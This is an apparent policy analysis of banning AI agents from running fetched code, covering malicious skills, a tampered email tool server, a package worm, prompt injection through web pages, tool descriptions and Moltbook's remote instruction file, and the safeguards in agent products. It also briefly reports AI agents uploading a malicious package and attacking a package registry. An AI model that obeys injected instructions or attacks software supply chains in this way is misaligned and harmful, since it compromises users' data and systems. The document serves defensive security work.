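Beurer-Kellner and colleagues come closest to measuring what a ban on fetched code would affect. They looked for skills that relied on outside addresses that could control the agent's behaviour at runtime, for example by supplying a script or new instructions. They found this in 2.9% of ClawHub's skills, 2% of the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh (another marketplace), and 21% of the skills they had confirmed as malicious.

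On these figures, fetching at runtime is a warning sign but a poor test of malice. If the percentages apply to all 3,984 skills and all 76 malicious ones, about 115 skills fetched something at runtime, and only about 16 of those were confirmed as malicious. A marketplace that banned the practice would have missed four out of five confirmed malicious skills and removed roughly 100 other skills, although some of those may also have been malicious.

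One skill in the larger group belonged to Moltbook, a website for AI agents. Its instructions had the agent check for a new version every few hours and download it. Moltbook's operator could use this for ordinary updates, but could also have sent malicious instructions to all 1.5 million users, according to Snyk's count. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise developers to make skills "fully self-contained packages" and leave updates to the marketplace. The browser extension rules follow a similar principle.

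Other surveys report much higher shares because they count different things. In *MalSkillBench*, 86.3% of malicious skills use fake prerequisites, and Snyk's scanner flagged a suspicious download in all 76 of its malicious skills. These skills tell someone to fetch malware once, during setup, whereas the 21% covers skills that can keep changing later. *ClawdPwned* reports "fetch-and-execute patterns" in 69.6% of malicious skills. It lists 49 skills as likely malicious, but no whole number out of 49 gives 69.6%, so the percentage must refer to a different group.

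Most skills contain no code to ban. In Koc and colleagues' collection, only 10% came with code files, and the rest were written instructions and supporting documents. A written instruction to download a program can do as much harm as a script that downloads it.

There is less evidence on tool servers. Noma Security, another company that sells protection for agents, examined hundreds of popular servers and skills and warned that a quarter of the servers expose agents to code execution. That figure describes what servers let agents do, and a server can run arbitrary commands for an agent without downloading new code itself. Noma also pointed out that skills are harder to change after approval than a server set to fetch its latest version, because skills are usually fixed files that someone must update by hand.

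### An altered tool server and a worm

One such change occurred in postmark-mcp, an unofficial npm tool server that let agents send email through a service called Postmark. In September 2025, about a week after version 1.0.16 appeared, Koi reported that it had added one line that secretly copied every outgoing message to an address the developer controlled. The fifteen earlier versions had worked as advertised, and Koi put the package's downloads at about 1,500 a week. The copying required no break-in or stolen password, because users were already sending their email through the server.

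The Shai-Hulud worm, which appeared on npm the same month, spread without anyone directing it. When an infected package ran on a programmer's machine, it searched for credentials. If it found an npm publishing token, it released infected versions of that programmer's packages. Researchers noticed the worm within about a day, but the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency soon counted more than 500 compromised packages. A second wave in November ran its code before installation had finished. Shai-Hulud did not target agents in particular, but an agent that installs packages all day on a machine with publishing rights is a good host for a worm like this.

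Agents have also carried out attacks. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a cybersecurity test that year (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*). Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, the Ruby language's package registry, in May (cited in Willison, 2026).

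### Which harms would a ban have stopped?

The answer depends on the incident and on how broadly the ban is read. A narrow reading covers code the agent downloads and runs directly, a middle reading adds packages the agent picks itself, and a broad reading covers all code that nobody accepted beforehand.

| Harm | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, through a tool server | No | No | Yes, if the user accepted the server before the attack |
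| Fake prerequisites on ClawHub | Yes, if the agent runs the installer | Yes, if the agent runs the installer | Yes, if the agent runs the installer |
| Theft written into the skill itself, as in Clawsights | No | No | No |
| The altered version of postmark-mcp | No | No | Yes, for existing users |
| Packages infected by Shai-Hulud | No | Only those the agent picks | Yes, for versions accepted before the attack |
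| Malware under an invented package name | No | Yes, unless the manifest lists it | Yes, unless someone accepted it |

A narrow ban would have done the most good on ClawHub, where the attacks were crude and numerous. But even there, it would restrict only the agent. Many of the skills also worked if the user installed the fake program by hand, and a user who trusts the skill may well do that when the agent refuses.

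The middle version guards against invented names and typosquatting, because a person has to name the package. It would not have helped FutureSearch's engineer, because the engineer had chosen the tool server and the server's developers had listed LiteLLM as a dependency. It is also doubtful that the agent fetched anything in that case. Cursor and its launcher fetched the code before any model was involved, so a rule covering only the model's actions would not apply.

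A broad ban would have stopped the LiteLLM attack on that laptop, because the malicious version didn't exist when the engineer set up the server. Such a ban keeps software at the version the user accepted, so it protects only people who accepted a good version. Someone who first set up the same tool server at 11:00 that morning would have accepted the malware, unless a reviewer had caught it first. The same is true of new users of postmark-mcp and anyone who installed Clawsights without reading it.

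Keeping software unchanged also preserves its flaws. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, every agent installed the vulnerable version that the project's files asked for, and a broad ban would have allowed this if someone had accepted those files. A rule for agents would also not have affected the programmers and build systems that downloaded LiteLLM that morning without using an agent.

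## Can code be told apart from data when a language model reads both?

A broad ban would have kept the malicious LiteLLM release off the FutureSearch engineer's laptop, and nobody would have disputed that a Python package is code. The stores' rules depend on the same kind of agreement about what counts as code, because they require logic to ship in the package, where reviewers can read it, and allow only data to come from outside. But much of what an agent reads during a task is ordinary English, which can change what the agent does without any interpreter running it.

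### Data that works like a program

Even in ordinary software, whether a file is code depends on the program that opens it. Suppose the shop owner keeps the sales figures in a CSV file, a table stored as plain text. Most programs treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as text, but a spreadsheet program treats it as a formula and calculates it.

A settings file can also turn into a program gradually. The coupon finder's developer might start with a list of discount codes, then add a condition for large orders, and later a way to repeat a step until the price stops falling. Once a format has conditions, repetition and somewhere to store intermediate results, it can express any calculation a programming language can. It is hard to say which addition made the file a program, which may be why Google left "complex" undefined.

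Rice's theorem limits how far reviewers can avoid this question by working out what the file will do. The theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property (unless all programs have it or none do). For any calculation, someone could write an extension that performs it and, if it ever finishes, sends the user's card number to a stranger. A procedure that could always tell whether an extension leaks card numbers could therefore also tell whether any calculation finishes, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

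The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but reviewers can still understand many particular programs, and they can fully analyse files in a sufficiently simple format. They can also reject whatever they don't understand. Google reserves the right to do this, so its reviewers don't need a method that works for every program. As a result, honest developers can have their extensions rejected because they are hard to analyse.

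It can be as hard to establish where code came from as what it does. In *User Scripts vs injected scripts with eval()*, Likely Logic (2025) asked Google about an extension that lets people write JavaScript for a note-taking site and then runs it as a string. Likely Logic didn't see how reviewers could verify where such code came from. Google's Oliver Dunk agreed that this was "the root of the problem", because the extension would look much like one evading the ban. He recommended the User Scripts API instead, which is exempt from the ban, so reviewers don't have to trace each string.

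### A browser agent as an interpreter

Chrome bans interpreters for complex remote commands, and a browser agent could almost be described as one. The agent's extension sends a page's contents to a model on the vendor's server, receives a list of steps and carries them out.

sshh12 (2026), in *Claude for Chrome Extension Internals (v1.0.56)*, described how Anthropic's extension worked, based on its source code. In a "quick mode", the model replied in a small command language. `C` and two numbers meant a click at that point on the screen, `T` typed text, `N` opened a web address, and `J` ran JavaScript that the model had written. The extension carried out a batch of commands, sent the model a screenshot and repeated this until a reply contained no commands. In its standard mode, the extension loaded the model's standing instructions from a server, so Anthropic could change how the agent behaved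 without submitting a new version.

There is a good argument that such an agent breaks the rule by design. The package contains the code for each command, but the choice and order of commands come from the server, and those decisions are the logic Google wants reviewers to see. Nobody could discern the agent's full functionality from the submitted files either, because it can do almost anything the user could do on a website.

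A defender could argue, with some justification, that clicks and keystrokes aren't complex commands. Google lets a remote file choose among features already in the package, and a reviewer can read the code for every type of click and list what a single step could affect. But every computer program is also a sequence of instructions from a processor's fixed set. The Georgia Tech researchers' news reader did harm by running approved code in a new order, and an agent on a banking site could make a transfer with only clicks and typing. The `J` command weakens the defence further, because the model can put any program in the JavaScript.

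Isolation is also a weak defence, because it protects users least in the tasks where they most need protection. Like the isolated code that Google exempts, a script that an agent runs inside a web page usually can't use the extension's special permissions. But if the user is signed in to the site, the script can act as the user there, and that access is often the reason for using a browser agent. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, people should use the extension for sites that need their signed-in browser, and a separate browser inside Codex for public pages.

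AI extensions seem to rely mainly on the exemption for the Debugger API. sshh12 found that Claude's clicks, typing and screenshots all went through this API. OpenAI lists "Access the page debugger" among the permissions its extension may request, and OpenClaw's *Chrome extension* uses the same API. Google requires extensions to use the API for its documented purpose, which it describes broadly as attaching to tabs to inspect network traffic, debug JavaScript, change pages "and more". Buying groceries for someone is not debugging in the ordinary sense, but Google also accepts that an extension can use the API to fetch and run remote code.

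sshh12 does not specify whether JavaScript that the model wrote also went through the API, so it is unclear whether the exemption applied to the riskiest command.

Google doesn't seem to regard any of this as a problem. *What's new in web extensions* (2026) reports that 17% of the extensions created for Google's store in the past year use AI. Walton (2026), in *Chrome Web Store policy updates*, announced four policy changes in July. None concerned remote code, though one banned extensions designed to get around the safeguards of AI services. Google's *Extensions and AI* states that models "are not considered remote hosted code". This exemption covers models that an extension downloads and runs on the user's computer, so it doesn't settle whether commands from a remote model count as remote code. It is still generous, because replacing an agent's model could change its behaviour more than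 a new script would.

For these extensions, Chrome has largely replaced review of the logic with a permission and a warning bar. This arrangement no longer depends on separating code from data. According to OpenClaw's documentation, using the API also avoids a consent prompt that Chrome shows for other remote debugging.

### Instructions in plain English

Databases once had a similar problem. A program would build a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed into a form, and an attacker could type part of a command instead of a name. The solution was to send the command and the name separately, so that the database never treats the name as a command. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) turns this into a general definition with three conditions:

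- The system decides whether an input is a command from the authenticated channel it came through, regardless of its content.
- The system can check this before it acts, and an attacker's input can't alter the result.
- Nothing classed as data can trigger an operation reserved for commands.

Language models don't meet these conditions. A model processes every token (a word or part of a word) through the same attention mechanism, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data, as *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) explains. Developers can put labels around untrusted text, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), the labels do not create a hard security boundary.

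The LLMON researchers tried to train this distinction into models by dividing text into typed blocks, each with its own identifier, and training the models to carry out an instruction only when an explicit call named the block containing it. Training can make a model more likely to respect such a boundary, but can't guarantee it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) cites attacks that tricked models trained to respect separators, and warns that attackers can search automatically for text that tricks a model.

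*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that even perfect separation wouldn't fully protect an agent, because data can still influence what it does, for example by changing the values it passes to a tool. The web tutorial in the charting task could falsely state that a certain charting package is the standard one, and the agent might install it while following the owner's request. A rule against obeying web pages wouldn't apply, because the page contains no instructions.

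### A text file that thousands of agents reread

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, shows how much a remote text file can control what agents do. Its skill updated itself and also told agents to regularly fetch a file called heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server and follow it. The original version, which Willison quoted, set the interval at four hours or more. On 5 February 2026 Moltbook changed it to 30 minutes by editing the file. Moltbook could send agents new instructions in English, without the hidden interpreter that ShadyPanda had needed to send its extensions new instructions every hour.

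*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.3 million posts from over 120,000 agents. It also identified six changes across 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and compared activity before and after each one. When Moltbook limited what new agents could do on their first day, the average number of actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Around 1 March, Moltbook redesigned heartbeat.md and added an instruction not to post "just because it's been a while". Daily posts fell by 48%.

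These comparisons had no control group, and the March figure is based on only four days of data. Moltbook's server may also have enforced the limits on new agents, in which case the drop doesn't show that agents obeyed the text. Another change, a ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main community, coincided with an 83% fall in such posts there. But their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so most of the drop came from a general decline in posting.

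Agents also ignored some of what they read. When Moltbook made upvoting an explicit step, the share of comments with any upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners also had some control, through files on their own machines that set an agent's personality and posting rules. English therefore programs an agent less reliably than code programs a computer. Still, by editing a text file, Moltbook probably changed what thousands of agents did, without any of their owners accepting a new version.

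### Tool descriptions that change after approval

A tool server can influence an agent in a similar way. It sends the agent a list of tools, each with an English description, and the model uses these descriptions to decide when and how to call a tool. Suppose the shop owner approves the currency converter when its description is "converts an amount between two currencies". A month later, the company adds to the description that callers should include their full sales file so that it can check the rates. No code on the owner's machine has changed, but the agent may now send the file.

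In *skill.md Is an Unsigned Binary With Your Keys*, Thor (2026) repeats a warning from the security company Checkmarx about "rug pulls", in which a server changes its tools between sessions while still appearing to comply with the rules. Thor gives no figures for how often this happens.

The agent's software could guard against this by storing the approved description and asking the owner to approve it again if even one character changes. That check is reliable because it doesn't require anyone to classify the text as code or data. But it wouldn't help with the converter's replies, which differ every time and enter the same prompt.

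### Why scanners built for code miss written instructions

A conventional scanner looks for recognisable features in code, such as known malware or a command that opens a connection to an unfamiliar server. A sentence asking the agent to attach the sales file has no such features. *MalSkillBench* measured how much this matters by running scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular harmless ones. The malicious skills carried their attacks in code, in written instructions, or in both.

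| Scanner | Caught, attack in code | Caught, attack in both | Caught, attack in text | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, fixed rules only | 46.9% | 72.0% | 18.7% | 9.6% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 96.5% | 98.9% | 83.1% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 99.1% | 74.8% | 15.5% |
| Sentry, with a language model | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.6% | 23.4% |

Cisco's fixed rules missed four out of five attacks in text. Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of them, so the results don't support the claim in the abstract of *MalSkillBench* that the best scanner also "collapses" on such attacks. However, Sentry's scanner also raised false alarms on almost a quarter of the harmless skills. Scanners that use a language model can therefore find malicious instructions, but they struggle to tell them from ordinary ones. Harmless skills also contain instructions to install programs,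 run commands and ask for login tokens.

The researchers generated most of the malicious skills themselves and used another model to judge whether the attacks in text had worked. Of the 703 malicious skills they collected from ClawHub, only 12 mainly targeted the agent's own goals, identity or instructions. The table is therefore better evidence of what scanners could miss than of what they miss now. Only 75.8% of the text attacks the team generated worked, compared with 94.5% of the attacks in code.

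*Do Not Mention This to the User* found that 84.2% of the vulnerabilities in malicious skills were in the main instruction file, so a scanner that checks only the scripts would miss most of them. Checking the text and the scripts separately can also miss vulnerabilities. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) describes a presentation-editing skill whose written steps and code could together leak the user's file during an ordinary edit. Rejecting every script that sends data elsewhere would block many legitimate skills.

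### Code the model wrote itself

If fetched code is objectionable because nobody reviewed it, so is the forty-line charting script. The argument for treating the script differently is that the shop owner chose the model that wrote it.

Chrome's exemption for user scripts has a similar basis, since users supply those scripts themselves. A script written by a model isn't quite the user's own, because a user who asks for a chart may never look at the code. It is more like a contractor's work, which the client accepts without inspecting. But accepting code the model writes doesn't mean agreeing to run third-party code it comes across while working.

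Running a stranger's setup script differs in principle from running a script the model wrote, because it requires the owner to trust someone new, while the owner already relies on the model for every other action. The model's script could still delete files by mistake, but a ban on fetched code isn't meant to prevent the model's own mistakes.

This reasoning becomes much weaker once the model has read something from outside. The model might write the charting script from the owner's request alone, copy it from the tutorial, or write it because of a hidden line in the tutorial. In each case the harness receives the script as the model's output and can't detect whether a stranger effectively wrote it. The vendor can also replace the model or rewrite its standing instructions on a server, so the owner has chosen a company more than a particular author.

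A consistent rule might exempt model-written code only while the model has read nothing but material the owner trusts. Once the model reads anything else, its scripts would fall under the same restrictions as fetched ones. Most agents would lose the exemption early in a task, because they routinely read web pages and other people's documentation.

### A rule about origin, authority or effects

A rule about origin would forbid an agent from running anything that wasn't in the accepted package. The rule is exact for files, because software can compare a package's hash with the approved one. It doesn't work for text, because most of what an agent reads comes from outside the package, and an agent that couldn't act on any of that text would be of little use. Exempting text would permit Moltbook's instruction file, and exempting model-written code would let the model retype a forbidden script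 and run it.

A rule about authority would let the agent take instructions only from people entitled to give them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* describes "trust layers", in which system instructions rank above the user's, and the user's rank above any in text from tools. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* similarly prohibits Claude from "Completing instructions from emails or web content". Such a rule comes closest to explaining what is wrong with prompt injection. But the shop owner may want the agent to follow the tutorial, which gives a stranger's page authority over how to draw the chart but not over the owner's passwords. The model has to judge where that authority ends while reading text that an attacker may have written.

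A rule about effects would limit what the agent can do, whatever it has read or run. It might forbid the agent from sending the sales file to an unlisted address. Anthropic prohibits Claude in Chrome from making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting files, regardless of the user's permission settings. Nobody has to decide whether the tutorial is code, or who really wrote the script, to apply such a rule. The rule would also apply if an altered tool description or a false statement on a web page led the agent to attempt a forbidden action.

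Rules about effects can be vague too. Anthropic requires permission before Claude enters "potentially sensitive information" into a website, and someone has to decide what counts as sensitive. Such rules also can't prevent harm done through an action the user has allowed, as when postmark-mcp copied emails that people were already sending through it. But software can check many effects directly, such as whether a program is connecting to an address that isn't on an approved list.

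Only the rule about effects has a reasonably definite meaning for everything an agent takes in. A rule about origin could also help with packages and installers, where a hash can show whether the code meets the rule. Authority would still matter for exceptions, because someone must approve them. Approval should come through a channel that neither the model nor a web page can write to, such as a button only the user can press.

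## What rules do agent products, marketplaces and governments already apply?

Claude Code's auto mode is the closest widely used equivalent to a ban on fetched code. It blocks some code because of where it came from, but lets the user authorise much of what it blocks. It also refuses to send private data to outsiders, even if the user asks. Auto mode became the default on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, and is now the usual starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan.

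### "Code from External"

Anthropic's "Code from External" rule treats cloned repositories and some data files like `curl | bash`. The version that Willison published in March 2026 bars the agent from, for example, running outside code with `make install` or `python script.py`, or opening a saved AI model from an outside source with `torch.load`. Anthropic adds that "local on disk" does not mean trusted.

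However, the repository where the session starts is trusted. The shop owner could clone the chart template by hand, confirm that they trust the folder and start the agent inside it. The agent could then run the setup script without breaking the rule, even though it could not run the same files after cloning them itself.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists running code cloned from external repositories among the actions that auto mode blocks. Anthropic's current documentation shortens the rule to "Downloading and executing code, like `curl | bash`" and does not mention cloned repositories, probably just for brevity. The command `claude auto-mode defaults` prints the full text, which comes with the software. Anthropic revises the rules between releases, so details may have changed since March.

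The exception for declared dependencies applies when the agent uses a standard command that reads the manifest, such as `npm install`. Anthropic's current summary also mentions lock files, which record the exact version of every package a project uses. Willison's objection, that the exception would have allowed the malicious LiteLLM release, is weaker for a project with a lock file, but the exception still covers projects that have only a manifest.

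The rules are less clear about the charting package, which the agent picked itself. The March wording excludes such packages from the exception for declared packages, but the block rule doesn't mention package installation. Anthropic describes its exceptions as cases where "a block rule technically matches but the action is benign". The exception for declared packages therefore implies that installing a package counts as downloading and executing code, so auto mode should block the charting package too.

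The check's design also affects what the rule can cover. A second model, the classifier, receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes file contents, web pages and command output so that an attacker's text can't influence the classifier directly. The classifier therefore receives the command to clone a repository but not the contents of its setup script, so it has to assess the script by its origin.

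Auto mode treats the forty-line charting script differently because the agent's own command contains the script's text. Anthropic instructs the classifier to evaluate what such a script would do, even if the agent first saves it to a file. In effect, the rule on origin doesn't apply to model-written code.

Several newer rules concern where packages come from. Auto mode blocks the agent from using a public package registry instead of a company's internal one, if the company has listed the internal registry or the user has mentioned it. It also blocks the agent from redirecting a registry setting to an outside address that doesn't fit the task. Such a redirect resembles the extra-registry trap in Bagmar and Saraf's tests, but there the bad address was already in the project files before the agent started.

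### When the user can lift the block

Auto mode's rules have four tiers, according to Anthropic:

- "Hard deny" rules block an action whatever the user says.
- "Soft deny" rules block an action unless one of the next two tiers applies.
- "Allow" rules are standing exceptions to soft denies, such as the one for declared dependencies.
- Explicit user intent lifts any remaining soft deny, if the user's message directly describes the exact action.

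In Anthropic's auto mode, "Code from External" is a soft deny, so users can choose to run a stranger's code during a session. The only built-in hard deny covers data exfiltration, which means sending private data somewhere it should not go. A user who wants to send private data to an outside address has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

General requests don't count as explicit intent. In Anthropic's example, asking an agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise it to overwrite the project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. By the same logic, "make a chart with this template" would probably not authorise running the template's setup script, but "run `setup.sh` from the template you just cloned" would. An approval covers one action unless the user says it also applies to future ones.

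Users can also tighten the rules by talking to the agent. If the shop owner says "don't install anything new", the classifier should block even declared dependencies. But this restriction exists only in the conversation, so it can be lost if Claude Code condenses a long session and drops the message.

An employer can add soft deny rules for its staff, but a developer's personal "allow" entry can override them, and Anthropic warns that the combination is "not a hard policy boundary". To set a firm boundary, an employer needs a hard deny or a deny rule in its centrally managed settings. A managed deny rule blocks the action before the classifier runs.

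Users can also remove the rule by accident. If they write their own list of soft denies and leave out the placeholder for the built-in ones, they lose all the built-in ones, including the block on `curl | bash`. A cloned repository can't remove the rule this way, because Claude Code ignores auto mode settings stored in the project folder.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier stopped most dangerous commands but missed some.

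The rule applies only in auto mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code normally asks before running most commands, including those that fetch content from the web. In `dontAsk` mode, it blocks anything it would otherwise ask about, so a company can limit the agent to read-only actions and commands approved in advance. That is fairly close to the stores' principle, although an approved `npm install` could still fetch new packages. The `bypassPermissions` mode skips almost all checks apart from deny rules. When Anthropic announced the new default in August, 25% of interactive sessions were starting in that mode.

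### Codex and Copilot restrict the network

OpenAI mostly limits what Codex can connect to. On a user's own machine, Codex runs commands in a sandbox without network access by default and has to ask before running a command that needs the network. The agent in the charting task would have to ask before cloning the template or installing either package, including the one in the manifest.

Codex restricts downloads more than Claude Code's auto mode does. But once the template was on disk, Codex could run the template's setup script without asking again, as long as the script stayed inside the sandbox. Claude Code's auto mode would block the same script because of where it came from.

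Codex can still read outside text even when its commands have no network connection. By default, its web search returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This makes it harder for an attacker to plant instructions on a page just before the agent reads it, but OpenAI advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

Users can let a second agent answer Codex's permission requests through a feature called Auto-review. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) include "running untrusted code" among the actions the feature should block, but explain that it approves risky actions if the user explicitly requests them. The short list in OpenAI's *Auto-review* covers leaks of private data, searches for credentials, weakened security and irreversible damage, but not untrusted code.

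OpenAI's policy grades actions by risk. Auto-review can approve low- and medium-risk actions, requires enough user authorisation for high-risk ones, and refuses critical ones. Whether the owner's agent could run a downloaded installer outside the sandbox would therefore depend on the risk level the reviewing agent assigned to it. A company can replace part of this policy with its own.

In the cloud version of Codex, whether code can be fetched depends more on when it is fetched than on what it is. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, setup scripts have full internet access, so a setup script could run `curl | bash` without breaking any rule. The agent starts after setup and is offline by default, presumably because a person wrote or approved the setup script before the agent had read anything from outside.

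Users who turn on internet access for the agent can choose an allowlist called "Common dependencies". It covers the main package registries as well as GitHub, GitLab and SourceForge, where anyone can publish code. An agent with this list could still clone the chart template or download an installer from a stranger's repository.

Another option limits the agent to HTTP methods meant for retrieving information. This doesn't stop downloads, but it blocks some attacks that send data out. OpenAI gives the example of a GitHub issue with a hidden command that posts the project's latest change to an outside server. The option would block that command, though an attacker might still hide data in the URL of an ordinary page request.

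OpenAI's own staff use Codex under tighter network rules than this preset. Codex can reach expected destinations, but OpenAI blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Codex must also stay inside a sandbox, so employees can't switch to the full-access mode that other users can choose.

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has the opposite default on packages. GitHub turns on a firewall for the agent, along with a recommended allowlist that includes the registries for Python, JavaScript and about ten other languages. The agent can therefore install the charting package without asking, even though nobody listed it in advance. GitHub says the firewall is meant to prevent leaks of code and other sensitive information, a different aim from keeping fetched code out.

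The firewall applies only to processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, not to tool servers or setup steps. It would therefore not cover an incident like FutureSearch's, which began with a tool server. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request (the proposed change to the project) showing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it.

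Since April 2026, organisations have been able to turn off the recommended allowlist for all their repositories, add their own entries and stop individual repositories from adding more, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). A company could use these controls to let the agent reach only an internal registry of packages its security team has checked. That would be much closer to store review than GitHub's default, under which each repository decides for itself.

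### One skill under three sets of limits

The strictest package rule among these products applies to skills on Anthropic's API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. According to Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, a skill on the API runs in a container with no network access and can't install packages at runtime. It can use only the packages Anthropic has already installed and the files that came with the skill.

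Suppose the shop owner's developer writes a charting skill that installs a package when it first runs. On the API the installation fails, so the skill works only if the package is already in the container or among the skill's own files. In Claude Code the skill has the same network access as any other program on the computer, subject to the permission mode. On claude.ai, its network access depends on user or administrator settings.

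The API's limits effectively impose a fairly broad ban on fetched code, and Anthropic doesn't have to identify such code to enforce it. A skill can still be unsafe, because the files it came with may include harmful scripts. Anthropic advises people to read every file in a skill from an unfamiliar source, and warns that even a trustworthy skill can become unsafe if its external dependencies change.

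Google permits more in a similar hosted service. According to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*, an agent with network access can run `pip install` or `npm install` while it works. The packages remain in a saved copy of the environment that later sessions can reuse, so a malicious package could be present even in a session that fetches nothing.

### What the marketplaces forbid

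Anthropic runs directories where users can find tool servers, skills and plugins for Claude. Its Software Directory Policy forbids listed software to "direct Claude to dynamically pull behavioral instructions from external sources". The rule resembles Chrome's ban on remotely hosted code, but it covers instructions written in English. Moltbook's skill would clearly break Anthropic's rule.

An earlier Anthropic policy had nearly the same clause, but it covered only tool servers and used "should not" instead of "must not". The current version also covers skills, and a neighbouring clause bans hidden or encoded instructions, much as Google bans obfuscated code in extensions.

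The policy has no matching clause for code. A skill could tell Claude to install a package or download a script without breaking the policy, unless it violated a more general rule, such as the one against evading Claude's sandbox. This is almost the reverse of Google's policy for the Chrome Web Store, which forbids remote logic and allows remote data. Anthropic may have concluded that a coding skill needs to install packages but rarely needs to follow new instructions from a website.

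"Behavioral instructions" is about as vague as Google's "complex commands". A tool server that looks up programming documentation returns pages full of instructions, and users want Claude to follow some of them. The clause seems aimed at software that makes Claude take ongoing direction from an outside source, but Anthropic doesn't define how that differs from ordinary reference material.

Review is also lighter than in an app store. Anthropic scans each submitted tool server automatically and by default lists it with a "Community" label. Only servers that Anthropic flags as especially useful get a slower review, in which reviewers test every tool, and earn a "Verified" label. Tools run the same way under either label. Anthropic also promises ongoing review, which matters because the operator of a remote server can change its code without submitting the change.

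Anthropic also requires developers to label each tool as read-only or as able to modify or delete data. Claude can run read-only tools without asking each time, so a false read-only label could remove the user's chance to refuse.

OpenAI applies comparable rules to all plugins in the directory that ChatGPT and Codex share, including those that consist only of skills. It requires each tool's description to match its behaviour and may reject an app whose behaviour is unclear from the description. Chrome reviewers can reject an extension for a similar reason, but they judge the submitted code rather than a description, which can stay accurate while the code behind it changes completely.

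In May 2025, Microsoft announced security requirements for tool servers on Windows. Developers would have to sign their servers' code, and a server could not change its tool definitions while running. Signing would let Microsoft trace and revoke a bad server, and fixed definitions would prevent the currency converter from quietly requesting the full sales file. Neither requirement would necessarily have stopped the altered version of postmark-mcp, which didn't need a new tool.

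ClawHub relies on automated scanners, which Koc and colleagues found can disagree with one another. None of these marketplaces controls what users install from elsewhere, which makes them more like the Mac App Store than the iPhone's. A developer whose skill Anthropic rejects can still publish it on GitHub, and a Claude Code user can copy it into a folder.

### Government rules on mobile code

Governments regulated fetched code long before AI agents existed. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls for US federal computer systems. Its control SC-18 requires an agency to define which mobile code is acceptable and to authorise, monitor and control the use of mobile code. Optional additions include blocking downloads of unacceptable code and running permitted code only in a confined virtual machine.

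SC-18 therefore lets each agency decide whether to impose a ban. It is also unclear how far the control covers agents, because NIST's main definition of mobile code is hard to apply to them.

Another control in the same catalogue, CM-7(5), may matter more in practice. It requires agencies to list the programs allowed to run on a system and block the rest, and NIST includes it in the standard set of controls for moderate- and high-impact systems. Strict enforcement would stop an AI agent from running a newly downloaded program. But if the Python interpreter is on the list, the AI agent could still run any Python script unless the agency also controls scripts.

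The US Defense Department used to sort mobile code by what it could access. A 2006 instruction put technologies such as ActiveX, which had broad access to the user's computer, in the riskiest category and JavaScript confined to a browser in the lowest. The department prohibited some of the riskiest technologies and required trusted signatures for others. The same method, applied to agents, would put an installer running on an unprotected laptop in the riskiest category and the same installer in an offline container much lower.

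Official guidance on agents has so far focused on limiting access and adapting existing controls. In August 2025, NIST proposed versions of its 800-53 controls for AI systems, with separate sets for single agents and groups of agents. That December, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection and advised them to limit the damage with safeguards that don't depend on the model.

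No law seems to specifically require or forbid a ban on agents running fetched code. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, but providers can choose how to achieve it. A provider could include a ban among its measures or use a sandbox instead.

Some laws could still limit how a vendor designs a ban. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, requires makers of digital products to fix vulnerabilities through security updates, so a ban that left no way to deliver updates could conflict with it. A vendor that cited security to block rival marketplaces might also face competition claims like those against Apple.

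| Rule | Scope | Exceptions | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, "Code from External" | Downloaded code, cloned repositories and data that can execute code, in auto mode | Declared dependencies, the starting repository | The user, by naming the exact action, unless an administrator has added a firm block |
| Codex on the user's machine | Network access for commands | Commands the user or Auto-review approves | The user, within limits an administrator can set |
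| Codex in the cloud | Network access after setup | Setup scripts, any domains on an allowlist | Whoever configures the environment |
| Copilot cloud agent firewall | Addresses the agent's commands can contact | Common registries, tool servers, setup steps | Repository administrators, unless the organisation fixes the settings |
| Skills on Anthropic's API | All network access and package installation | Pre-installed packages, files in the skill | Anthropic |
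| Anthropic's directory policy | Software that makes Claude pull instructions from outside | Instructions in the listed software itself | Anthropic, though users can install unlisted software |
| OpenAI's directory rules | Tool descriptions and labels that don't match behaviour | Changes behind a description that stays accurate | OpenAI |
| Microsoft's 2025 requirements for Windows | Unsigned tool servers, tool definitions that change at runtime | Signed updates | Microsoft |
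| NIST control SC-18 | Mobile code on US federal systems | Whatever the agency defines as acceptable | The agency |

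## Could a ban on fetched code be enforced for agents?

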